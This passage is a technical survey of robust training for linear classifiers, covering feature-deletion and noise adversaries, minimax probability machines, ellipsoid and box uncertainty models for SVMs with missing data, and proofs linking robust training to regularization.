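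The cap also keeps the training problem linear, and it helps even without a simulated adversary in training. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues trained SVMs with several penalties, then attacked them by changing a few words in spam or adding keywords to malicious PDF files. The SVM that penalized the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. A later malware detector, Sec-SVM, gives every weight its own upper and lower limit, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) explains.

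### A Perceptron that trains on damaged examples

The linear program takes a lot of computation to solve. Dekel and colleagues wrote a solver that exploits its repeated structure, which reduces the work from $O(nd^3)$ to $O(nd^2)$ operations per iteration and the memory to $O(nd)$. For a pair of MNIST digits, with about 14,000 images of 784 pixels, each iteration still takes roughly 200 billion operations, and they expect about 100 iterations to be enough for most problems. Their solver needed a server with 16 GB of memory for MNIST. In the 2008 version, they used a general-purpose solver and had to split the training data into chunks, train on each one and average the weights.

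Their second algorithm avoids the linear program. It is based on the Perceptron, a method from the 1950s that corrects the weights as it reads examples one at a time. For each example, the adversary deletes the permitted set of features that causes the greatest loss. If the loss is not zero, the algorithm adds $\tau\,y\,x_j$ to the weight of every surviving feature, where the step size is $\tau = B\sqrt{(d+1)/(2n)}$, and clips the weights to the range from $-B$ to $B$. The adversary keeps deleting any feature that dominates the score, so that feature tends to stop gaining weight while the others catch up.

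The final classifier is the average of all the weight vectors produced during training. If the absolute feature values of each input add up to at most 1, the average loss during the run exceeds that of the best fixed weights within the cap by at most $B\sqrt{2(d+1)/n}$. A similar bound holds for the averaged classifier on new inputs. The algorithm keeps only the current weights and their running average in memory. In the experiments, it was somewhat less accurate than the linear program when features were deleted and somewhat more accurate when they were corrupted.

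### What the theory guarantees

Globerson and Roweis gave no bound on FDROP's error on new data. Dekel and colleagues prove one for linear classifiers with capped weights. With high probability, the share of new inputs the adversary can cause to be misclassified is at most the share of training examples that fall short of a chosen fraction of their required margin, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. That term increases with the number of features and with the cap. The proof uses the fact that changing each weight by a small amount proportional to $v_j$ changes the margin on any surviving set by at most a constant multiple of $V(S)$. Since the required margin $V(S)/P$ is also proportional to $V(S)$, such a change alters the margin by at most a fixed fraction of what is required, whichever features survive.

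The bound is loose at the scale of the experiments. For a pair of MNIST digits with 14,000 training images, equal values, a budget of 50 and a cap of 0.1, the bound on the error at 95 per cent confidence is about 27 per cent, even if every training example meets its full margin.

### From deleted features to noisy ones

A second theorem covers features that are replaced by noise. The adversary still chooses which features to damage but doesn't control their new values, which are independent random numbers between −1 and 1 with mean zero. The theorem assumes that all features lie in the same range and are equally important. The noise from $N$ damaged features could add as much as $BN$ to the score, but its sum is typically of order $B\sqrt N$ because independent noise terms partly cancel.

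The theorem requires a safety margin $\gamma$ of at least $B\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. The probability of an error under noise is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the probability that the worst deletion leaves a margin below $\gamma V(S)/P$. With 50 damaged features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the required $\gamma$ is about $21B$, less than half of the $50B$ that the noise could reach if every term reduced the margin. The 2008 version required only half this safety margin, which is too little for noise that can take any value from −1 to 1.

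Dekel and colleagues conclude that, for large enough problems, a classifier can withstand as much corruption as deletion. This depends on many features carrying overlapping information, so that the margin on the surviving features grows in proportion to $d$ while the noise grows only like $\sqrt N$. The conclusion then holds even if the adversary damages a large fixed fraction of the features, but it is not guaranteed for a data set with only ten features.

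The theorem also fails if the adversary can choose the new values. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study an adversary who can set a few features to any number. Even one such feature prevents every linear classifier from doing better than guessing, because a large enough value outweighs all the others. Their nonlinear classifier discards the largest and smallest products of weight and feature before adding the rest.

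*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the features among several classifiers that vote. If each feature belongs to only one classifier, a corrupted feature can change only one vote. On the task of recognizing italic letters, 25 such classifiers had a test error of about 6 per cent, and corrupting any five features could not raise the error on the same test data above about 10 per cent. This method also needs redundancy, because each classifier uses only a fraction of the features.

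If the system can detect which features are corrupted, it can set them to zero, which turns corruption into deletion. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of sensor failures, supports this approach for more recent models. When the system could reliably detect failures and intervene on the inputs, training with randomly dropped inputs reduced the average loss of accuracy to near zero. All the robust training methods in the benchmark increased the error on clean data.

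If we know which features are missing, we can also use different weights for each set of missing features. In *Learning with Missing Features*, Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett (2011) argue that a single weight vector can be a poor compromise. In their example, one feature predicts the label perfectly and another is right 80 per cent of the time. Under squared loss, no fixed weights do well both when the first feature is present and when it is missing. The objection is weaker for classification, where only the sign of the score matters. If both features are ±1, weights of 3 and 1 give the correct label whenever the first feature is present and the label predicted by the second feature when the first is missing.

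### How much did the new methods gain?

Dekel and colleagues began with an artificial data set of 1,000 examples with 20 features and flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random. They then added two copies of the resulting label as extra features, giving each a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1. With one copy deleted from the test data, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error was 0.477, close to guessing, because it had put almost all its weight on the copies. The linear program's error with $N = 20$ was 0.22, against a minimum of about 0.2 set by the flipped labels. That budget was just enough to delete both copies, so the test suited the method, as FDROP's first experiment did.

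The main experiments used four public data sets. For each test example, a simulated adversary ranked the features by contribution per unit of value and deleted them in that order for as long as the budget allowed. In the corruption tests, it replaced each chosen feature with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The table combines the results for the linear program and the Perceptron, which performed similarly.

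| Data | Features | Compared with the SVM | Compared with FDROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | Better under deletion, no difference under corruption | No difference |
| Spambase | 57 | Better under both | No difference |
| USPS digits, 45 pairs | 256 | Better under both | Better under both |
| MNIST digits, 45 pairs | 784 | Better under both | Better under both |

Dekel and colleagues attribute this pattern to redundancy, which is higher in images and gives a better method more room to improve. Differences in feature value could also explain it. In these tests, the adversary could attack features only up to a total value. The linear program and the Perceptron had trained against the same kind of limit, but FDROP had trained against an adversary whose limit counted every feature equally. On Spambase, where the values were close to equal, the advantage over FDROP disappeared. The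 experiments do not separate the effects of redundancy, feature values and the cap.

The 2008 version includes a comparison that followed Globerson and Roweis's protocol, with 50 training examples and features deleted at random, regardless of their values. The linear program clearly beat FDROP's published results on Spambase and on the digits 4 and 7. This is evidence that the method has some advantage of its own, at least with very little training data and mild damage.

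The simulated adversary also did not always choose the most damaging deletions. It chose them by contribution per unit of value, which is optimal when all values are equal but can fail otherwise. With a budget of 4, it would delete a feature with contribution 1 and value 1 before one with contribution 3.6 and value 4, leaving too little budget to delete the second. The measured errors are therefore lower bounds on the errors an adversary could cause within the budget.

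### What the feature values assume

Dekel and colleagues set the values from the training data. For each feature, they found the threshold that best separates the two classes, then measured the mutual information between the label and whether the feature exceeds that threshold, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then rescaled the values to sum to $d$. An informative pixel therefore uses more of the adversary's budget than an uninformative one.

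On MNIST, the choice of feature values decided the outcome. When Dekel and colleagues gave all pixels equal value, even a small budget let the adversary "completely devastate" their own classifiers as well as the SVM and FDROP. With mutual-information values, the same budget covers far fewer useful pixels. For example, if 200 of the 784 pixels carried all the information in equal shares, each would have a value of 3.92, and a budget of 50 would let the adversary delete 12 of them instead of 50. The adversary could also delete the other 584 pixels without using any of its budget, but would gain little by doing so. The MNIST results therefore show robustness to an adversary for whom the most useful pixels are the hardest to damage.

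Dekel and colleagues defend this assumption by suggesting that a designer could use more fault-tolerant sensors for the important pixels. That would justify high values for pixels that have such sensors. Without them, a scratch or smudge is no less likely to hit an informative pixel than any other. Mesterharm and colleagues assumed the opposite in their tests, using mutual information to choose relevant features to corrupt.

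How hard a feature is for an attacker to change may be unrelated to how informative it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than rent new servers. The difficulty can also depend on the direction of the change, since removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. They used such knowledge to set limits on the attacker and trained decision trees to detect spam links on Twitter. Their best model was 10.6 times as costly to evade as one trained in the ordinary way.

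Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, use a budget much like that of Dekel and colleagues, in which the costs of changing individual features, in dollars for example, can be added up. The defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Mutual information does not provide such a bound, because it assigns a high cost to any informative feature, even a telltale word that a spammer can misspell for free. The classifier is then less protected than its budget suggests.

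## What if each input is known only to lie in some region?

Dekel and colleagues study corruption that destroys only a few features. Ordinary measurement error is milder but can affect every feature. If a blood pressure cuff is accurate to 5 points and shows 130, the true value could be anywhere from 125 to 135. A missing value is a more extreme case, though the other features usually give some idea of what the value was. A designer can handle both by replacing each exact input with a region of possible inputs, or with a probability distribution over them.

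### Using only means and covariances

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to whole classes. Its minimax probability machine uses only each class's mean and covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The adversary may choose any distributions with those means and covariances, and the method looks for the linear boundary with the lowest worst-case probability of error.

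For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score $w\cdot x$ has mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, which equals the length $\|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|_2$. Suppose the decision threshold lies $t$ standard deviations from the mean score. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability that the score reaches or passes the threshold:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \frac{1}{1+t^2}.$$

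No smaller bound is possible without knowing more about the distribution. For $t=3$ the bound is 1/10, and a score that takes just two values attains it. The score is exactly at the threshold with probability 1/10, and otherwise it is a third of a standard deviation from the mean on the safe side. If the score were normally distributed, the probability of an error would be only about 0.1 per cent.

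The machine maximizes the smaller of the two classes' distances $t$. At the optimum the distances are equal, and because rescaling $w$ doesn't move the boundary, the problem becomes

$$\min_w\ \|\Sigma_+^{1/2}w\|_2+\|\Sigma_-^{1/2}w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1.$$

This is a second-order cone program, and $t$ is one divided by its minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, for example, $t$ is 2 and the classifier is right at least 80 per cent of the time on each class. Assuming normal distributions would give the same boundary but a higher predicted accuracy.

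In *Minimax Probability Machine*, the conference version of the work, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on 50 random splits of each data set, training on 90 per cent of the examples.

| Data | Guaranteed accuracy | Test accuracy | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
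| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% |

The method was about as accurate as the SVM even though it used only means and covariances. Its guarantee held every time but was loose, and on the diabetes data it was lower than the accuracy of guessing. The guarantee also requires the means and covariances to be correct, and in practice they are estimates. The conference version left the effect of estimation errors open, and the journal version deals with it through a simple modification of the input data.

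### A safety margin for each example

One mean and one covariance per class don't capture how precisely each input was measured. *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* (Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, 2004) gives each training example its own normal distribution. *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola, 2006) drops the assumption of normality. It requires the margin of example $i$ to reach $1-\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the loss as before, with probability at least $\kappa$ under every distribution with mean $\bar x_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$.

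The same Chebyshev bound turns this into an ordinary constraint. The margin has mean $y_i\,w\cdot\bar x_i$ and standard deviation $\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|_2$. If the mean lies $t$ standard deviations above $1-\xi_i$, the probability of falling short is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. This is no more than $1-\kappa$ when $t\ge\sqrt{\kappa/(1-\kappa)}$, so the requirement becomes

$$y_i\,w\cdot\bar x_i\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}}\;\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|_2 .$$

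In the earlier example, $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$ and the margin is 2. If the two features have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$. The amount added to the required margin therefore equals the factor in front of the norm.

| $\kappa$ | Factor, any distribution | Required margin | Factor, normal distribution | Required margin |
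|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 1.28 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 10.95 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The input just meets the distribution-free requirement for $\kappa=0.5$ and falls short by 2 for $\kappa=0.9$. Under a normal distribution, the problem reduces to the ordinary SVM at $\kappa=0.5$, and a smaller $\kappa$ makes the factor negative and the problem nonconvex.

### Ellipsoids and boxes

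The same constraint has a geometric meaning that needs no probabilities. Write $r$ for the factor and suppose that the true input can lie anywhere in the ellipsoid

$$(x-\bar x_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\bar x_i)\le r^2 .$$

Substituting $x=\bar x_i+\Sigma_i^{1/2}v$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $r$, and the score changes by at most $r\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|_2$ within it. Requiring a margin with probability 0.9 under every distribution with that mean and covariance is therefore the same as requiring it at every point within three standard deviations of the mean.

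El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis had proposed a box instead of an ellipsoid in a 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*. Each feature has its own interval, so the term subtracted from the margin is again the sum of each absolute weight times its feature's error range. Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2021) show in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine* that training then remains a linear program if the penalty on the weights is the $\ell_1$ norm.

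The box can be too cautious because it allows every feature to be at its worst value at once. With half-widths of 0.2, the box subtracts 1.4 from the margin in the example, while the ellipsoid that just fits inside it subtracts 1. The gap widens with the number of features. For 100 features with equal weights and equal ranges, the box subtracts ten times as much as the ellipsoid. That caution is justified if nothing is known about how the errors combine, but excessive if they are independent and mostly cancel.

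### Missing values as regions

Imputation, a common way to handle a missing value, fills the gap with an estimate and then treats the estimate as a measurement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also keep the estimate's uncertainty. They estimate each class's mean and covariance from the incomplete data with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating the statistics. They then use these statistics to compute the mean and covariance of each example's missing features, given its observed ones.

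For instance, suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the first is 1 and the second is missing, the estimate for the second is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Imputation uses only the 0.8, while the robust classifier also subtracts $0.6\,r\,|w_2|$ from the margin, which discourages a large weight on a feature that often has to be estimated. A new input has no label to indicate which class's statistics apply, so the method fills in the missing features once for each class and keeps the version that lies more standard deviations from the boundary.

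Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on three medical and radar data sets with 270 to 768 examples. They deleted half of the features from either 50 or 90 per cent of the examples and averaged the results over ten random versions of each data set. Their error measure counted an input as wrong if any point of its ellipsoid was on the wrong side of the boundary. This measure favors the robust classifier, which was trained against the same ellipsoids. With 50 per cent of the examples incomplete, the robust classifier was only marginally better than an SVM trained on imputed data, but with 90 per cent the gain was significant. The robust classifier's ordinary error did not get noticeably worse as $\kappa$ was increased to give more protection.

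Shivaswamy and colleagues also measured the ordinary error on filled-in test inputs. To tell handwritten 3s from 8s, they deleted 75 per cent of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image. Over ten repetitions, the robust classifier had a lower error on every measure than the SVM with imputation. On three smaller data sets, they deleted half of the features from every test input, and the robust classifier, with a suitable radius $r$, came very close to the error of an SVM trained and tested on complete data. They reported the test error for each radius but gave no rule for picking one in advance. The largest radius they tried on these data sets was 1.4, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of only about 0.66.

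### Should an unknown value count for or against the classifier?

Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, made the opposite assumption in 2004. They suppose that the true input lies within a distance $\delta_i$ of the recorded one and treat its position as one more unknown to estimate, so training chooses the position that fits the label best. The best position is $\delta_i$ away from the recorded one, in the direction that increases the margin. The constraint is the pessimistic one with the sign reversed:

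$$y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\delta_i\|w\|_2\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i .$$

An example with margin 0.2 and $\delta_i\|w\|_2=1$ has an ordinary hinge loss of 0.8, a pessimistic loss of 1.8 and an optimistic loss of 0. A poorly measured example near the boundary can therefore dominate pessimistic training but have no influence on optimistic training.

The reversed sign makes the problem nonconvex. Bi and Zhang alternate between training an SVM on the shifted inputs and shifting the inputs again to suit the new weights. For linear classifiers, they also found a convex version that replaces the penalty with a limit $\|w\|_2\le W$. When this limit is tight enough to matter, the solution reaches it, so the bonus becomes the constant $\delta_iW$ and imprecise examples need a smaller margin.

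They tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data in which the noise varied from example to example. With a linear target and 20 training examples, the SVM had an error of 8.9 per cent and the new method 6.1 per cent. With 150 examples, the errors were 2.1 and 1.6 per cent. They also separated odd from even handwritten digits after rotating the images by up to 8 degrees. With 500 training images, the error fell from 18.91 to 16.10 per cent.

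An ordinary SVM could have matched the gain on the digit images. Bi and Zhang gave every image the same $\delta$ and solved the convex version, so every example needed a margin of $1-\delta W$. Dividing the weights by that margin gives an ordinary SVM with the same boundary and a looser weight limit, $W/(1-\delta W)$. The gain therefore reflects weaker regularization. An optimistic model of this kind can do more than an ordinary SVM only when some inputs are less certain than others, as in the artificial data.

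The right assumption depends mainly on how precise the inputs will be when the classifier is in use. Bi and Zhang wanted to recover the correct classifier for clean inputs from corrupted training data, and they evaluated it on clean data. The optimistic assumption suits that goal if the labels are reliable, for example when old records come from a poor sensor and new inputs will come from a better one. But under this assumption a recorded input on the wrong side of the boundary by less than $\delta_i$ no longer counts as an error, so setting $\delta_i$ too large hides real mistakes.

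Pessimism is sound when the inputs will be less precise in use, or when someone will choose the errors. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) gives the example of training data collected with an expensive sensor for a system that will run on cheaper ones. If the same random noise affects both training and use, neither extreme is clearly right. Bi and Zhang mention the argument that the noise can then be ignored because it affects both phases similarly, but they call this argument non-rigorous and aim to improve on it. Ginodi takes a middle course, minimizing the average loss under normally distributed noise around each input while an adversary chooses the shape of the distribution. The resulting classifiers were as accurate as SVMs and slightly better in some cases.

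### Gains on real data

Later work in operations research has mostly kept the pessimistic assumption and looked for less conservative regions. Faccini and colleagues start from an SVM variant that first finds the weights, then shifts the boundary without rotating it, to misclassify as few training examples as possible. They compared box-shaped regions, ellipsoids and a distributionally robust version on ten public data sets with 68 to 4,435 examples and 4 to 279 features.

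In the distributionally robust version, each input is a random variable confined to a box. Its average distance from the recorded value is also limited along each of the principal directions, in which the class varies most or least. Since the score is linear, only the input's mean matters. The model is therefore equivalent to confining each input to the part of the box that satisfies these limits, so it can never be more cautious than the box alone.

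The robust classifiers helped most on data sets with few examples, while the distributionally robust version reached higher accuracy as the data sets grew. On small data sets, some of the benefit may come from regularization, as with Bi and Zhang's digits. The results don't show that the regions described the real measurement errors, because the designer sets their size according to how reliable the data seem.

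Maggioni and Spinelli's *A novel robust optimization model for nonlinear Support Vector Machine* later extended this approach to curved boundaries and to more than two classes. *Robust support vector machines via conic optimization* (2024) instead changes the loss. The hinge loss grows without limit, so a single outlier can move the boundary a long way, which makes it especially harmful to assume the worst about badly measured examples. The paper derives a convex loss that is closer than the hinge loss to a count of errors, and reports that the resulting classifier is competitive with a standard SVM.

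### The cost of cone programs

The minimax probability machine takes little computation to train because its optimization problem has only two norms, however many examples there are. Lanckriet and colleagues report that solving it takes $O(d^3)$ operations for $d$ features. Estimating the covariances from $n$ examples takes about $nd^2$ more.

Giving each example its own ellipsoid adds $n$ cone constraints. With full covariance matrices, a general-purpose interior-point solver needs on the order of $nd^3$ operations per iteration. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 480 billion operations, and the covariance matrices contain over 600 million entries. If the errors of different features are independent, the matrices are diagonal and each iteration takes about $nd^2$ operations, or 600 million here.

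Avoiding cone constraints does not always make the problem smaller. The distributionally robust model of Faccini and colleagues is a linear program, but it has about $6d$ variables per training example. On their largest data set, with 36 features and about 3,300 training examples, it has about 725,000 variables, compared with about 3,400 for the box or ellipsoid model.

Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest replacing each region with points drawn at random from it, so that a standard SVM solver can train the classifier. The number of points needed grows with the number of features. With 34 features, about 1,700 points per example are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most a tenth of the region violates the constraint. This guarantee is weaker than the cone constraint's, because the worst point may be in that tenth. *Clustering based large margin classification* (Saketha Nath,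 Bhattacharyya and Murty, 2006) instead reduces the number of cones by grouping the training examples into clusters and using the Chebyshev bound to impose one cone constraint per cluster. The size of the problem then depends on the number of clusters, but the method assumes that each cluster spreads equally in every direction.

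## Is robust training more than regularization?

In minimax training against a norm ball, the adversary's term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ grows with the weights, as an ordinary penalty does. Bi and Zhang's digit experiment also amounted to training an ordinary SVM with a different penalty. If robust training always reduced to regularization, a designer could ignore the adversary and tune $C$. Whether it does depends largely on how the adversary may divide its budget among the training examples.

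### One budget for the whole training set

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an exact equality for an adversary with a shared budget. This adversary may move any of the training examples, but the lengths of the moves must add up to at most $T$. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for every weight vector

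$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le T}\ \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)\;=\;\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\bigr)+T\,\|w\|_* .$$

Minimizing the left side is minimax training with no penalty at all. Minimizing the right side is ordinary training with a norm penalty.

The proof bounds how much the adversary can raise the total hinge loss, then shows that the adversary can reach the bound. Moving an example by a distance $a$ lowers its margin by at most $a\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. Since the distances add up to at most $T$, the total loss can rise by at most $T\|w\|_*$. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget $T$ on one misclassified example, because any drop in that example's margin raises its loss by the same amount. Data that no linear classifier can separate always contain such an example, whatever the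 weights.

Suppose three examples have margins 3, 1.2 and 0.5 and the weights have dual norm 1. The ordinary hinge loss is 0.5, all from the last example. With a shared budget of 0.6, the adversary lowers that example's margin to −0.1, and the loss becomes 1.1, which is the ordinary loss plus the penalty of 0.6.

The theorem's penalty is on the norm, whereas the usual SVM penalizes $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$. Varying the strength of either penalty produces the same family of classifiers, but the conversion between the two strengths depends on the data. The matching budget is $T=\|w\|_2/C$, where $w$ is the trained weight vector. An SVM trained with $C=10$ whose weights end up with length 5 is therefore the minimax solution for a total movement of 0.5, or 0.0005 per example if spread evenly over 1,000 examples.

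The same equality holds if the adversary may move only one example, by at most $T$, because the best attack with a shared budget moves only one example. An ordinary SVM therefore has a worst-case guarantee, but a weak one for anyone who expects all the inputs to change.

### Why separable data break the equality

If the margin of 0.5 is raised to 1.5, all three examples have zero loss. The adversary's best target is then the example with margin 1.2. The first 0.2 of its budget lowers that margin to 1 without causing any loss, and the remaining 0.4 increases the loss. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.4, while the penalty formula gives 0.6.

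Xu and colleagues note that the formula remains an upper bound in such cases, but the two training problems can have different solutions. Doubling the weights in this example doubles the lowest margin to 2.4 and the adversary's effect to 1.2, so the worst-case loss falls to zero, while the penalty rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Minimax training without a penalty doesn't favor small weights once the adversary can't cause any loss.

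The equality requires an example on which the loss is already rising at its steepest rate. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) states the condition in this form for other losses and points out that the logistic loss never meets it. The slope of the logistic loss approaches its maximum only as the margin goes to minus infinity.

### A budget for each example

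Most of the methods in the earlier sections give every example its own budget. For a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary's term then goes inside each hinge:

$$\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

The three examples with margins 3, 1.2 and 0.5 show how much this changes.

| Budget | Margins after the attack | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |
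| 0.6 shared | 3, 1.2, −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 for each example | 2.4, 0.6, −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 for each example | 2.8, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.7 |

The budgets of 0.2 add up to 0.6, the same as the shared budget, but the adversary does less damage with them because two of them add no loss. The example with margin 3 stays above the point where loss begins, and the one with margin 1.2 only just reaches it.

An example with a margin of at least $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ adds nothing to the per-example objective, so it has no influence on the weights. Each example with a smaller margin adds the adversary's term, $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, once, so the pressure to shrink the weights is weak if most of the data lie far from the boundary and strong if most lie close to it. An ordinary penalty has the same strength in both cases.

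With the logistic loss, the change is gradual. For $\varepsilon=0.6$, a small increase in the adversary's term raises the losses of the examples with margins 3, 1.2 and 0.5 at rates of 0.08, 0.35 and 0.52, respectively.

Xu and colleagues consider per-example budgets too conservative, because they allow the worst error in every example at once. To cover every case that a shared budget of $T$ allows, per-example budgets must let each of the $n$ examples move by $T$, or $nT$ in total. They cite experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert in which an ordinary regularized SVM often did better than a per-example robust one when the noise was neutral. Their argument is good for measurement noise, which rarely moves every example in the worst direction. It doesn't apply to a spammer, who can disguise every message without using up a shared budget.

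### When the boundary is the same anyway

The per-example objective is not an ordinary regularized loss, but with the hinge loss and the same $\varepsilon$ for every example, it leads to the same boundaries. Every example then needs the same margin, $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Dividing the weights by this number, as with Bi and Zhang's method, gives a vector $u$ with the same boundary, and the worst-case loss becomes

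$$\frac{\sum_i\max(0,\ 1-y_i\,u\cdot x_i)}{1-\varepsilon\|u\|_*}.$$

If another vector had a smaller hinge loss than $u$ and a dual norm no larger, it would make the numerator smaller and the denominator no smaller, so $u$ could not be the minimizer. The best $u$ therefore minimizes the ordinary hinge loss under a limit on its dual norm, as a norm-regularized SVM does.

The linear version of the problem in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic* (2021) combines a Euclidean budget for each example with the usual Euclidean penalty. By the same reasoning, its solution has the same boundary as an ordinary SVM with a smaller $C$. If the budget limits each feature separately, the equivalent SVM has an $\ell_1$ penalty as well as the Euclidean one.

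In these cases the assumed adversary determines the type and strength of the penalty, and a designer who tried the right penalties at many strengths would find the same classifier. Robust training is still useful when there is no damaged data for tuning the strength. But minimax training with the hinge loss gives boundaries that this tuning would miss only if the permitted changes differ between examples, as they do in FDROP and in the methods that give each input its own ellipsoid.

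For classifiers that can draw any boundary, per-example training is also regularization, in a broader sense. The robust error is the ordinary error plus the share of correctly classified inputs that the adversary can push across the boundary. Those inputs all lie near the boundary, so the extra error acts as a penalty on the boundary's length that is heavier where the data are dense. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on this interpretation. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), one consequence is that when several classifiers share the lowest possible error, adversarial training selects one with the shortest boundary as the adversary's budget shrinks to zero.

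### Does robustness explain why SVMs generalize?

Xu and colleagues also use robustness to prove that SVMs are consistent, meaning that as the training set grows, their error approaches the lowest error any rule could achieve. Earlier proofs relied on measures of how rich the set of possible classifiers is, or on how little the result changes when one example is removed. Their proof treats the test examples as disturbed copies of the training examples.

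Take equally many training and test examples from the same source, and suppose that all inputs lie in a bounded region. Divide the region into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Then pair each test example with an unused training example that has the same label and lies in the same cell. As the number of examples grows, each cell's share of the training examples approaches its share of the test examples, so the unpaired share $u$ goes to zero. Each paired test example is a training example moved by at most $\varepsilon$, which can raise its loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Counting every unpaired example as an error gives

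$$\text{test error}\ \le\ u+\varepsilon\|w\|_2+\text{average training hinge loss}.$$

The right side is the SVM's objective plus $u$. The bound holds for all weight vectors at once, including the one that training selects. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly enough as the data grow, the first two terms vanish. Reaching the lowest possible error also requires a kernel that lets the classifier approximate any boundary.

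The abstract describes this result as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The proof supports a narrower claim, that tolerance of small shifts is enough to control the gap between training and test error without measuring the richness of the set of classifiers. It does not rule out the older explanations, which lead to the same conclusion. It replaces one of the four steps in an existing proof by Steinwart and reuses the other three.

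The bound is also far too loose to explain performance on real data sets. For ten features between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the proof needs more than 200 million cells. Guaranteeing that at most a tenth of the test examples remain unpaired then requires more than 100 billion training examples. The proof assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show how well an SVM performs when an attacker moves inputs much further than $\varepsilon$.

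### The lasso as robust regression

The link between penalties and disturbances was known before the SVM theorem. In 1997, El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that regression designed to withstand any disturbance of the whole data table up to a fixed overall size is equivalent to regression with a Euclidean penalty. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows a similar equivalence for the lasso, a widely used regression method whose $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

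Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row for each example and one column for each feature, and let $y$ now be the list of numbers to predict. The adversary may add to column $j$ any vector $\Delta_j$ of length at most $a_j$. Then

$$\max_{\|\Delta_j\|_2\le a_j}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2\;=\;\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_j a_j|w_j| .$$

The worst-case length of the error vector is at most its original length plus, for each column, the limit on that column's disturbance times the absolute value of its weight. This holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The adversary reaches this bound by disturbing every column so that each change lengthens the error vector in its current direction. If two examples have errors of 3 and 4, the error vector has length 5. With weights 2 and −1 and a limit of 0.5 for each column, the worst-case length is $5+0.5\times3=6.5$. With equal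 limits and columns scaled to equal length, the worst-case length is the lasso objective, except that the lasso usually squares the error, which only changes the strength of the penalty.

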